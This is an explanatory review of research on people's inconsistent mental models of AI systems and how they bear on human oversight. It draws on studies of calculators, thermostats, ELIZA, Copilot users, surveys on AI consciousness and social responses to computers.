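# Inconsistent beliefs about what an AI is, and how they affect human oversight

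## What is a mental model of an AI, and what does overseeing one require?

A mental model of an AI system is a person's set of beliefs about what the system is, what it can do and how it works. People use these beliefs to predict what the system will do and to decide how to deal with it. For example, someone who thinks of a chatbot (a program that answers messages in ordinary language) as a kind of search engine will expect its answers to come from a source, while someone who thinks of it as a friend will expect it to remember them and care about them. The same person may think of it in both ways in one evening. A person's mental model is inconsistent if their beliefs about a system cannot all be true, or if those beliefs change with the situation or with how a researcher asks about them.

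This matters because lawmakers and engineers depend on those users. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires effective human oversight of some AI systems, which means that a person has to notice when something goes wrong and step in. A person whose picture of the system keeps shifting might do that well at one moment and badly at the next. Experiments can test whether this happens, and the ideas behind those experiments come from research on much simpler machines.

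### Calculators and thermostats

In *Some Observations on Mental Models* (1983), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman describes watching people do arithmetic on three types of hand-held calculator. He asked them to think aloud and questioned them afterwards. He argued that people build a mental model of a thing by using it, and that the model need not be accurate, and usually isn't, so long as it works. He made six general observations. Mental models are incomplete, and people have only a limited ability to "run" them in their heads. They are unstable, in the fairly narrow sense that people forget the details of a device they have not used for a while. They lack firm boundaries, so people mix up similar devices. They contain superstitions, and they are parsimonious, in that people will press extra keys to save themselves some thinking.

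Norman's calculator users pressed CLEAR several times before starting a new problem, whichever calculator they were using. One of the calculators needed two presses to clear everything, and the other types did not need clearing before a new problem. Yet when one user had to clear the display in the middle of a problem, that person hesitated, unsure what else would be erased. Norman concluded that most people's understanding of their devices is "surprisingly meager, imprecisely specified, and full of inconsistencies". He relied on observation and interviews, so we cannot tell from his evidence how common each habit is.

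He also introduced notation for these models. The system itself is *t*. An engineer or teacher has a conceptual model of it, C(*t*), and aims to make that model accurate, consistent and complete. The user has a mental model, M(*t*). A psychologist who studies the user produces C(M(*t*)), a model of the user's model. Nobody can observe M(*t*) directly, so when a study finds that someone's beliefs about an AI conflict, the conflict may be in the beliefs themselves, or the study's questions may have created it.

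A wrong mental model can serve the person who holds it quite well. For *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, the anthropologist Willett Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about how they heated their homes and found two theories of how a thermostat works. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and holds it steady by switching the furnace, which runs at a single speed, on and off. In the valve theory, the dial sets how much heat comes out, as a tap sets the flow of water. Heating engineers consider the feedback theory simplified but essentially right, and the valve theory wrong.

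Kempton's clearest valve theorist was a well-educated man in his thirties, "Bill", who compared the dial to a car's gas pedal. If he was cold he might turn it up high for a while and then back down. The furnace produces heat no faster that way. But Kempton worked through several situations in which the valve theory gives good advice:

- In cold weather a valve theorist turns the dial up. The feedback theory makes this look pointless, yet in many houses the outlying rooms do get colder, and turning up the heat helps.
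- A person who comes into a cold house still feels cold when the air reaches the right temperature, because clothes, walls and furniture warm up more slowly. A higher setting for a short time is more comfortable.
- The valve theory predicts that lower settings burn less fuel. That is true, though the real reason is that a cooler house loses less heat through its shell.

The feedback theory is "correct" about how the thermostat switches the furnace, but it can mislead people on the last point. One woman told Kempton that her husband used it to insist, wrongly, that turning the heat down at night saved no fuel because the furnace would have to warm everything up again.

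The valve theory does worse when the best thing to do is leave the dial alone, because it encourages constant fiddling, and anyone who forgets to turn the dial back down wastes fuel. Kempton had hourly records of thermostat settings from 26 townhouses in New Jersey, and in one of them somebody changed the setting about every waking hour. He attributed this to the valve theory, but he had not interviewed that household and acknowledged that its members might have been fighting over the temperature. A person who holds the valve theory can also behave as if they held the feedback theory. Bill sometimes set the dial once and waited, as a feedback theorist would, because he felt that blasting the heat was sinful.

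From his own interviews and two small studies by other researchers, Kempton estimated that 25% to 50% of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. He suspected that most people combined the valve and feedback theories, but had no formal data for this. In one of the two studies, researchers asked 43 college students how they would heat a cold house as fast as possible. The share who would turn the dial past the temperature they wanted ranged from 24% to 46%, depending on what the researchers had asked beforehand about similar situations. Such answers may not come from a settled theory. The education researcher Andrea diSessa had argued that what look like coherent folk theories of everyday physics are really collections of fragments, and that different situations call up different fragments. Kempton thought the ideas in his interviews were more connected than that, but granted that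 the word "theory" might suggest too much coherence. If diSessa's view holds for AI, a user who gives two incompatible answers may have a collection of fragments rather than two competing models.

### What a user can hold beliefs about

Users can misunderstand more about an AI than about a simple device like a thermostat. They may have beliefs about what kind of thing it is (a tool, an adviser, a companion), what it can do, how it works, where their data go, and what they owe it, if anything, such as politeness. A user can be right about one of these and wrong about another. An engineer may know how a language model produces text without knowing how long the company keeps the conversations.

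*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler division, taken from earlier research on music recommendation. A functional mental model is knowledge of how to use a system. A structural model also includes knowledge of how the system works inside. The difference can matter a lot for safety. The paper cites research on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Drivers who understood its operating logic were better able to override unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only how to work the controls. But the division barely covers privacy or obligation, and a person with a good structural model can still be confused about both.

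Suppose a man thinks of a chatbot as a private notebook that talks back. He also knows that a company stores his messages, and he types in the details of his sister's illness. His beliefs about what the chatbot is and where his data go seem to conflict, since a notebook is hardly private if a company has a copy. But he may have meant "notebook" only as a figure of speech, or he may have weighed the risk and accepted it. We would have to question him carefully to find out.

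### Four findings that look alike

"Inconsistent beliefs about AI" can refer to any of four findings, and writers often cite a study of one as if it showed another. The thermostat can illustrate all four, although the last case in the table is invented.

| Finding | Thermostat case | What a study has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief | Bill's valve theory | A belief with how the device works |
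| Difference between people | A wife who thinks turning the heat down at night saves fuel, and a husband who does not | One person's belief with another's |
| Change over time | Bill's brief adoption of the feedback theory | One person's beliefs on two occasions |
| Contradiction within one person | Someone who believes that the furnace has a single speed and that a higher setting makes it produce heat faster | Two beliefs that one person holds about one device at the same time |

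A single user is inconsistent only if their beliefs change over time or contradict each other. Bill's valve theory was mistaken, but his analogies, habits and predictions mostly agreed. The husband and wife disagreed with each other, but each may have been consistent. Likewise, if half of the respondents to a survey call a chatbot a tool and half call it a companion, it may be that none of them believes both.

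A change in someone's beliefs over time may not be an inconsistency, because people also change their minds when they learn something. With an AI, the system itself may have changed too. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) points out that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so the user is dealing with a meaningfully different chatbot at the 500th interaction than at the 10th. A new belief may then be an accurate belief about a new situation. Bill's change was less reassuring. While answering Kempton's questions, he worked out a partial feedback theory to explain why his parents' furnace turned itself on and off at night. Seven months later he said that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to using the thermostat as before. Even during the interview he had not contradicted himself, because he treated his parents' thermostat as more sophisticated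 than the others.

Contradiction is the hardest of the four to establish, and a gap between what people say and what they do is weak evidence for it. Some of Norman's users pressed ENTER twice on their calculators while telling him that once was enough. The extra press took almost no effort, and the habit saved them from having to remember what each machine needed. They did this without holding incompatible beliefs about the calculator.

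### What oversight asks of a person

Oversight, as Rismani and colleagues summarise the regulatory idea, is a user's ability to notice, question and intervene when a system's output may be inappropriate or harmful. For someone who uses a chatbot, or an AI agent that carries out tasks on the user's behalf, we can break this into four acts:

- **Setting trust:** deciding how far to rely on the system for the task at hand. This depends mostly on beliefs about what it can do.
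- **Detecting errors:** checking the output and recognising what is wrong with it. A user who knows how the system works may have a better idea of where to look.
- **Controlling disclosure:** deciding what private information to give it, which depends on beliefs about where the data go.
- **Overriding:** rejecting, reversing or stopping what the system recommends or does. Here it can also matter what the user thinks is owed to it.

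Disclosure belongs on the list, even though it does not fit neatly under "notice, question and intervene", because a user who shares a secret by mistake usually cannot take it back. A person may be good at one of these acts and poor at another. For example, someone who checks every figure in a chatbot's answer may still tell it things they would never tell a colleague.

People can trust an automated system too much or too little. In 1997, the automation researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave these errors their usual names, misuse and disuse. As Fabes and colleagues summarize them, misuse is relying on a system beyond its competence, and disuse is rejecting or neglecting a system that could have done the job. Automation bias, which is closely related to misuse, is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or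 to miss a problem because the aid raised no alarm.

These problems can arise even when a user's beliefs are consistent. A person who consistently overrates a chatbot will consistently misuse it, but a designer or trainer at least knows which way to correct them. Inconsistent beliefs would be harder to correct, because the same person could misuse a system one day and neglect it the next, and a warning that helped with one problem could make the other worse. System safety researchers, whose work Rismani and colleagues review, already count inconsistent, inadequate and incomplete mental models among the main obstacles to effective control. But their field developed around aircraft, medical devices and vehicles, and its conclusions may not apply to a chatbot whose failures are subtle and rarely cause immediate harm.

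### ELIZA

ELIZA is the first well-known case of a conversational program that people seemed to credit with understanding even though they knew what it was. Weizenbaum wrote the program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and described it in *ELIZA* (1966). It scanned each typed sentence for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one, and tried to fit the sentence to a template for that word. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could split the sentence into four parts around "you" and "me", discard the opening, swap the pronouns and add a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". Any other word in place of "hate" would have produced the same kind of reply. When ELIZA found no keyword, it printed an all-purpose remark or reworked something the user had typed earlier.

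Its most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who mostly turns the patient's statements into questions. The choice was shrewd because patients assume that a psychiatrist's questions have a purpose. If a psychiatrist hears about a boat ride and answers "Tell me about boats", the patient does not conclude that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption came from the speaker, as did the knowledge and insight that people went on to attribute to the program.

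Weizenbaum wrote that once a program's workings are explained in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", and he meant his paper to do this to ELIZA. A year later, however, Weizenbaum (1967) reported in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that his secretary had asked him to leave the room after typing a few sentences to the program, even though she had watched him work on it over a long period and knew it was a machine. In a 1976 book, quoted in *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023), he recalled being startled at how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR, and "how unequivocally they anthropomorphized it". Reading far more understanding into a computer's words than they warrant is now known as the ELIZA effect.

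The secretary's request is weak evidence that she believed, at some level, that the program understood her, although it is often read that way. Weizenbaum does not report asking her what she believed, and her request makes sense without any such belief. She may have been typing something personal and wanted Weizenbaum, her employer, to leave the room because he was standing there while the machine printed the whole exchange on paper.

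The way Weizenbaum introduced the program complicates the other cases too. In the same article, he wrote that new users of DOCTOR were told to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and not to leave that role under any circumstances. People who follow such instructions will seem to believe in the machine whether or not they do. Still other users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but their belief was wrong rather than contradictory.

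Weizenbaum thought that real contradictions were likely. He wrote that a person's beliefs may be well organised in professional matters, but that in more emotional areas they may be loosely organised "and even contain many contradictions". He also thought that people explain away a conversational partner's odd replies for as long as they can, sometimes by crediting the partner with even more insight, until the excuses become too many and they replace their whole picture of the partner with another. The anecdotes didn't test either idea, and controlled experiments on social responses to computers came only decades later. But Weizenbaum had wanted to study something close to this. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues from the 1966 paper and a recently discovered manuscript that he wanted a platform for research on how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a machine tells them,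 and never set out to build a chatbot.

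## What shows that people's beliefs about AI are inconsistent?

Weizenbaum suspected that people's beliefs about a conversational program might contradict one another, but he had only anecdotes. Researchers have since watched people use chatbots, read their chat logs, interviewed them and surveyed the public on whether AI is conscious. Most of this work shows that people are wrong about AI or disagree with one another. The few apparent contradictions within one person's beliefs come mainly from interviews, and most of them can be explained without assuming that the person's beliefs are inconsistent.

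### How people think a chatbot finds its answers

In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 students use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in the sidebar of a web browser. The students had used other assistants, such as ChatGPT or Siri, but not Copilot. Each student thought aloud while looking up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planning a weekend outing. An interviewer then asked the students why they thought Copilot had given those answers and how much they trusted it.

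Participants felt that rewording a question would change Copilot's answer, yet they commonly expected the same question, asked again later, to produce the same answer. These seemingly conflicting beliefs are consistent if Copilot looks up its answers. A search engine's results depend on the words used and stay much the same when a search is repeated. This explanation also fits participants' expectation that a repeated question would get the same answer only if Copilot's sources had not changed.

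The most common view of Copilot in the study was that it is a search engine, which is close to the truth. Copilot runs a web search, and a language model writes an answer based on the results. But the language model has an element of chance, so the same question can get a different answer even when the sources stay the same. The students who expected the same answer every time were wrong, though their mistake followed sensibly from their other beliefs.

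Their prompting habits conflicted more openly. Some wrote as much as they could, because they thought a detailed prompt gets a detailed answer. Others split a task into several short prompts, because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones. Still others wrote as they would to a person, because they thought Copilot responds like one. They had picked up these habits from trial and error, friends and social media, and nobody mentioned using guidance from the company. These are disagreements between people, however, and Seymour and colleagues do not describe anyone who believed both that long prompts help and that Copilot misses details in them.

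People can also give the same answer but mean different things by it. Most participants thought that Copilot chose its information by popularity, so a questionnaire would have recorded a consensus. When the interviewer pressed them, however, they defined popularity differently. Some meant the top results in a search engine, and some meant the pages with the most visitors. One meant claims that appear repeatedly across sources, and another meant answers that earlier users had liked.

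The students' statements about checking are a better candidate for inconsistency. They commonly said that they would check anything with real consequences before acting on it. In the sessions, though, they were usually satisfied if a citation was present and saw no need to open it. One participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, thought a citation was reliable because it seemed to come from a National Health Service trust. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to be about conversations with people in distress, and "thyme" was part of a mnemonic. The participant still thought Copilot's answer was correct because it sounded logical, but then began to have doubts.

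Like the extra key presses of Norman's calculator users, this gap between words and actions is weak evidence of conflicting beliefs. Little was at stake in a question about thyme in a paid study, so the students may have been following their own rule. The exchange does show how much a recorded belief can depend on when the interviewer stops asking. If the interviewer had stopped a few questions earlier, the same participant would have been recorded as trusting the citation.

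One remark in the study does look like a flat contradiction. All 20 participants considered Copilot a clear example of AI, and all of them used it on a laptop. Yet one said that AI at the moment was "on my phone, not on my laptop". This participant had previously used ChatGPT and the chatbot inside Snapchat, a phone app, and may have been talking about their own devices. A follow-up question would probably have clarified this.

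Chat logs avoid the influence of an interviewer, but researchers cannot ask the users questions. O'Brien, Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, drew 500 conversations about the programming language Python from WildChat, a public collection of over a million chats recorded in 2023 and 2024. The WildChat chatbot could not open web pages, run code or remember earlier conversations, so a user who asked it to do any of these things had probably misunderstood what it could do.

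The researchers set aside about 90 conversations that were not in English or not about Python. In 50 of the rest, at least two researchers agreed that the user may have had a misconception. Twenty of these users seemed to expect web access, for example by pasting in a link to a dataset. Fourteen asked for checks that would require running the program, and four referred to an earlier conversation as if the chatbot remembered it.

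O'Brien and colleagues call these findings inferences, not measurements, because a user may paste in a link just to see what happens. When three more members of the team labelled 29 of the conversations, their labels matched the earlier ones only modestly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.43 to 0.50, below the 0.8 researchers usually want.

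Even if every label is right, the logs show only that some beliefs are wrong, not that they contradict each other. They also show how an unchanged belief can become wrong. OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a tool for running Python code in 2023, at first as an option and later by default. Someone who believed "the chatbot can run my code" would have been right about that version of ChatGPT but wrong about WildChat's chatbot.

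The conversations about debugging offer weak evidence of something closer to contradiction. Some users asked for code guaranteed to be free of errors, which nobody can promise without running it. But users also often pasted in error messages from their own computers, which suggests they knew the chatbot could not run the code itself. A user who did both might hold two incompatible beliefs, or might have learned that demanding perfection gets better code. The researchers could not tell which, and left such cases among the misconceptions they could not confirm.

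### Part human, part machine

If Weizenbaum was right that contradictions are more likely in emotional matters, people who use a chatbot for emotional support should have more inconsistent beliefs about it than people who use it for recipes or code. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 adults who turned to AI for emotional support at least once a week. Over two weeks, participants wrote 92 diary entries about their conversations, and many shared transcripts. Each then gave one interview of 25 to 75 minutes.

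In the interviews, 22 of the 24 participants described what the researchers call an "artificial human". They described human-like qualities, such as the convincing illusion of talking to a person and something resembling a personality. They also described machine-like ones, saying that it processed information, seemed objective, and had no feelings or life of its own. One participant, whom the researchers call Syrl, said the AI had come to seem like a friend, "maybe like, you know, best friend". In the same interview, Syrl said it did not understand them "on a semantic or an emotional level".

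Syrl called the AI a friend while saying that it had no face, body or real emotions. Most studies don't record one person talking about AI in two ways on the same occasion, as this one does. But Syrl's two statements are not clearly incompatible. Other participants spoke of role play or of suspending disbelief. The participants seem to have known that the relationship was peculiar and to have described it accurately.

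A mixed mental model of a chatbot can be consistent, since a chatbot is a machine that holds human-like conversations. People contradict themselves only if they make opposite claims about the same property, such as that the AI cares about them and that it is incapable of caring. A participant called Xiam came close to the first claim, saying that certain versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI, seemed to care about people. But Xiam described this as how it felt "subjectively", and the paper does not quote Xiam as denying that Claude cares.

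The diaries could have recorded beliefs changing from one day to the next, but the form's questions were about why people had turned to the AI, what they had experienced and how far they had trusted it. The "artificial human" theme came from the interviews. In one diary entry, Xiam felt somewhat unseen by the AI, and in the next, more seen, but Xiam had rewritten the AI's instructions in between. Such a change is hard to interpret because the AI changed as well as the person's reaction to it, a problem that Fabes and colleagues raised about chatbots with memory.

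The same mixture of human and machine appears in a much larger study. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain their choice. They recruited about 1,000 people a month through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Their 12 months of data, collected between May 2023 and August 2024, contained 11,790 usable metaphors. They used software to group the answers by meaning, then merged similar groups by hand until 20 remained.

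The most common metaphors were a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Less common ones included a teacher (3%), a friend (2%), a god (1%) and a thief (0.5%). Over the period, people became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less likely to compare it to a computer, a search engine or a mirror.

To measure how human-like a metaphor was, Cheng and colleagues used a language model that estimates how well a word fits a gap in a sentence. They put the gap where the metaphor mentions AI and calculated

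A = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

where P is the model's estimated probability for each word. "He is a teacher" is a more likely sentence than "It is a teacher", so A is above zero and the metaphor counts as human-like. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. The researchers also scored warmth and competence by comparing each answer's meaning with lists of words that people associate with each quality. Warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%.

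These scores may work well enough on average, but they can be odd for a single answer, so they would be a poor guide to what any one person believes. For example, "It grinds my gears" scored as warm, and "Like an imaginary friend" scored as cold.

The study could not show inconsistency within a person because each person gave only one metaphor and the researchers recruited a new group every month. A rise in the share of people who call AI a friend may mean that individuals changed their minds, or that the people who signed up in 2024 differed from those who signed up in 2023. Someone who wrote "search engine" might have written "friend" on another day or when thinking of a different AI.

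Sorting each answer into one group can hide a mixture of ideas within it. One person wrote that AI is as "if google pretended to be a human", and the researchers filed this under search engines. Another described AI as a genius friend without much emotional capacity, which they filed under friends. Both answers would also fit the "artificial human" quite well.

### Is AI conscious? It depends how you count

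People may not literally believe the metaphors they use, but surveys on AI consciousness measure belief directly. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has run one such survey of US adults since 2021. That year, before ChatGPT was released, 18% thought sentient AI already existed. By 2023 the figure was one in five, according to *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024). In late 2024, 17% said yes, 45% said no and 38% were not sure, as Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) report in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*.

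The share of people who believed in sentient AI hardly changed, even though the metaphors in Cheng's study became noticeably more human-like during part of the same period. These findings are compatible because someone can compare AI to an assistant or a teacher without thinking that it feels anything.

Pauketat and colleagues also put their 2024 questions to a second group, recruited through Prolific. Only 11% of this group thought sentient AI existed, and 64% thought it did not. The two groups differed significantly on 82% of the survey's items, even though the researchers had chosen Prolific's "representative sample" option. Differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably explain the gaps. This is a reason for caution about Cheng's percentages too, which also came from Prolific.

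A different way of counting can change a result by much more than the gap between 11% and 17%. *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) is the usual source for the claim that most people think AI is conscious. The University of Waterloo publicised the study with the words "most people say yes". *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026) summarises it more carefully, stating that most participants attributed at least some form of consciousness to language models.

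"At least some" can include people who attribute almost no consciousness to AI. In a later experiment on trust, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked people to rate ChatGPT from 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100, "clearly has conscious experiences". Someone who answers 5 has very nearly said no, but counting every answer above 1 would put them in the majority who attribute some consciousness to AI.

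*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) reports that over 90% of the 123 people it surveyed thought that AI could experience consciousness in some way. At the end of the survey, they rated how likely it was that AI could experience subjective consciousness, on a scale from 1 ("completely unlikely") to 5. The reported percentage includes everyone except the eleven people who chose 1, so it counts anyone who chose 2, and presumably thought it unlikely, together with anyone who chose 5.

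*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion from a similar question. Participants rated how likely it was that a computer could ever become conscious, again from 1 to 5. The average was 2.28, significantly below the midpoint, and the paper concludes that people thought it relatively unlikely.

If that paper had counted every answer above the minimum, the same answers could have produced the headline "Most people think a computer could become conscious", because more than half of the participants chose 2 or higher. This follows from the average and standard deviation of the answers. Let Y be the number of points by which a person's answer exceeds 1. Y has an average of 1.28 and a standard deviation of 1.18, so the average of Y² is 1.18² + 1.28², or about 3.03. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the share of people with Y above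 zero is at least 1.28² / 3.03, or about 54%.

Counting every answer above zero as a belief that AI might be conscious is also misleading for experts. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median probability of 1% that AI with subjective experience already existed in 2024. At least half of them therefore gave a probability of 1% or more and would count as granting AI some possibility of consciousness, though most people would call a 1% probability a no.

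| Source of the figures | What people judged | Possible answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauketat and colleagues, main sample | Whether sentient AI exists | Yes, no, not sure | 17% yes |
| Pauketat and colleagues, Prolific sample | Whether sentient AI exists | Yes, no, not sure | 11% yes |
| *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* | How likely it is that AI could experience consciousness | 1 to 5 | Over 90% above 1 |
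| *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* | How likely it is that a computer could ever become conscious | 1 to 5 | Average of 2.28 |
| *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, on AI researchers | How likely it is that AI with subjective experience existed in 2024 | A probability | Median of 1% |

The survey questions also differ. Some are about whether conscious AI exists now, and others are about whether it could ever exist. In the main sample of Pauketat and colleagues, 35% thought sentient AI was possible, about twice as many as thought it existed. Results also depend on whether people can answer "not sure", as more than a third of that sample did when asked whether sentient AI exists. If a survey offers only numbers, these people have to pick one, and almost any number will count as granting AI some consciousness.

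Question order may matter too, as it did when researchers asked students about thermostats. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked about ChatGPT's consciousness before asking about 20 specific mental states, such as planning and fear. The 123 people in the survey with the 90% headline answered the general question last, after a questionnaire about how conscious language models seem. The questionnaire may have made the idea feel less strange to them, or made them more sceptical. We can't tell by comparing the two studies, because they also used different samples, scales and wording. Someone would have to ask randomly chosen people the same questions in different orders.

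### Asking the same person twice

*AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) describes an earlier survey in which the same feature of a chatbot's writing made some people more inclined to think it conscious and others less inclined. Averaging the two groups' answers would make people look undecided, even if each person had a firm view.

Stable totals can also hide people who change their minds. Suppose that 17% of a group say that sentient AI exists, and 17% say so again a year later. They could be the same people both times, or everyone who said yes could have switched to no while an equal number switched the other way. To find out which happened, researchers need to link each person's two answers.

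None of the studies above reports doing this. The University of Waterloo's announcement of Colombatto and Fleming's results leaves variation "within the same people across time" to future research. Fabes and colleagues write that chatbots evoke different responses "even in the same person at different times", but their theoretical paper has no new data.

Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people about false or misleading answers from ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. Some interviewees recalled trusting ChatGPT little at first, then more as they saw its advantages. Others said they trusted it less after noticing mistakes. Memories of past attitudes are not very reliable, since people may adjust them to fit what they think now. Even if these memories are accurate, the interviewees had good reasons to change their minds.

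A real test would ask the same person, in one sitting, about two incompatible claims about one system. The Sentience Institute's survey comes close by accident because it covers both whether sentient AI exists and whether it is possible. Anyone who thinks it exists but is not possible has contradicted themselves. The published totals do not show how many people did this. The researchers have released their data, though, so someone could count them if the same people answered both questions.

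Such a count would include people who were not paying attention. Someone who picks at random from "yes", "no" and "not sure" on both questions has a one in nine chance of saying both that sentient AI exists and that it is impossible. If 10% of the sample answered like this, about 1% of the sample would contradict themselves by chance. That would be about half of the contradictions in a study that found a rate of 2%.

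Careless answers affect the simpler results by very different amounts. Random answers could account for the whole 17% who said that sentient AI exists only if about half of the sample answered at random, which seems unlikely. But a random answer on a scale from 1 to 100 has a 99% chance of being above 1, so almost every careless respondent adds to the majority who supposedly see some consciousness in AI.

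Cheng and colleagues included questions to check that people were paying attention, prevented them from pasting in text, and removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's. These measures catch people who don't read the questions or who get an AI to answer for them, but would not catch someone who reads the question properly and types the first comparison that comes to mind.

Survey researchers often identify careless respondents by looking for contradictory answers, which makes carelessness hard to screen out in a study of inconsistent beliefs. Removing these respondents may exclude people whose beliefs about AI do conflict, but researchers who keep them may mistake inattention for conflicting beliefs. To help tell the two apart, researchers could ask a similar pair of questions about something familiar, such as a washing machine, and see whether people contradict themselves more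 often about AI. Asking people to explain their conflicting answers would also help, as the remark about phones and laptops suggests.

Some papers make stronger claims about contradiction. *The Embodied Hijack* (2026) cites a systematic review which found that users consistently ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to artificial agents while acknowledging that the agents have none. If users mean this literally, it is the kind of contradiction that the other studies fail to establish. But they may be speaking figuratively, as people do when they say that a car doesn't want to start, and that would not show that their beliefs are inconsistent.

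## When people treat an AI as a mind, do they believe it is one?

People may thank a chatbot, confide in it or feel guilty for snapping at it, and still say that it is only a program. They may be acting out of social habit, or playing along with a pretence, as they would at a puppet show. They may half believe that the chatbot has a mind, or react as if it had one while believing that it doesn't. Or they may hold two conflicting beliefs that come up in different situations. The explanation matters because reminding someone that the chatbot is a program will do little if they already have that in mind.

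### Politeness to a computer

In the 1990s, the communication researcher Clifford Nass and his colleagues ran experiments in which people seemed to treat computers like other people, and their theory became known as "computers are social actors". Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed the experiments and argued that people apply social rules to computers mindlessly. When a machine uses words and responds to them, people fall back on habits they learned with other people, without asking whether those habits make sense. This would explain why people might be polite to a computer even if they don't believe it has a mind. Nass and Moon also argued that anthropomorphism could not account for the results.

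The best-known experiment, published in 1994, relied on a common white lie, in which students usually give kinder opinions of a lesson to the teacher who taught it than to a colleague who asks on her behalf. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment as closely as she could. Each participant sat at a desktop computer, which displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. The program, which called itself "this computer" and never "I", then gave a 12-question test, marked the answers and praised its own teaching, so that the polite response would be obvious. Participants then rated the session on adjectives such as "friendly" and "competent", either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room.

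In the original study, the average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one. The participants were Stanford students who used computers every day, and many wrote their own programs, so they presumably knew that a computer has no feelings to hurt. But each group had only ten people. In a study that small, a difference has to be nearly a full standard deviation to be statistically significant, so the significant differences tend to be exaggerated.

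Heyselaar tested 132 people in the Netherlands and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. Her sample was large enough to rule out anything close to the original difference, though it could have missed a small one. She suggests that people respond socially to a machine only while it is new to them. As she reads earlier studies, people responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to Amazon's Alexa, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. Her experiment did not test this explanation, and chatbots may still have been new to people in 2003.

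Heyselaar also suggests a simpler explanation, that people now expect computers to be connected, so her participants may have assumed the first computer would "see" what they typed into the second and been polite on both. Both of her averages are close to the polite average from 1994, as we would expect if this were true, although ratings by American and Dutch students nearly 30 years apart are hard to compare. She left out the original study's third group, who gave their ratings on paper. Including it might have helped test this explanation, since people who were being polite to both computers should have been harsher on paper.

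Her result concerns desktop computers, and chatbots are far better at conversation. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies comparing how people treat a human partner with how they treat a chatbot, robot or virtual human that performs equally well. People were less generous to the artificial partners and showed less moral concern for them, including less guilt. But they disclosed about as much personal information to artificial partners as to human ones, and relied on them about as much.

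These averages are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the theory. In a 1996 book, which Heyselaar quotes, Nass and Byron Reeves wrote that "all people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media". If that were entirely true, it shouldn't matter whether people think their partner is a machine. The averages still fit a weaker version, in which habits such as answering a question carry over to machines easily, while guilt depends more on what people think they are dealing with. People feel less guilt towards machines on average, but some do feel guilty towards a chatbot.

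A mindless habit should weaken when people pay attention to what they are doing. If users keep thanking a chatbot right after reading and considering a notice that it is a program, mindlessness probably doesn't explain their behavior.

### Playing along

Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, argue that people know a social robot is a machine and treat it as a depiction, like a statue or a puppet. A visitor looking at Michelangelo's *David* can say "That is marble from Carrara", "That is a statue" and "That is David, about to fight Goliath". All three are correct, because the first is about the material, the second about the depiction and the third about the character. Clark and Fischer think that a robot such as Honda's Asimo has the same three aspects, and they also class voice assistants such as Siri as depictions. On this account, a person can say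 that a chatbot is only a program and also thank it without being confused, because the remark is about the machinery and the thanks are addressed to the character.

Their evidence includes how fast people switch between the two. In one recorded encounter, a robot called Smooth served water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" in English. One of them, whom Clark and Fischer call Beth, raised her glass and replied "Cheers". She then tilted her head towards her friends and spoke to them in Danish, which would have been rude in front of an English-speaking guest. Her friends did not play along. In other studies, the share of people who returned a robot's greeting ranged from 40%, for a robotic wheelchair in a laboratory, to 97%, for a humanoid robot that offered to shake hands with children. Clark and Fischer take this variation as evidence that the response is not automatic.

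Pretence can also produce real emotions. When researchers showed 150 women a film clip of a mother grieving for her daughter, about 20% cried, and presumably none of them thought the actress had lost a child. Guilt towards a chatbot may work the same way.

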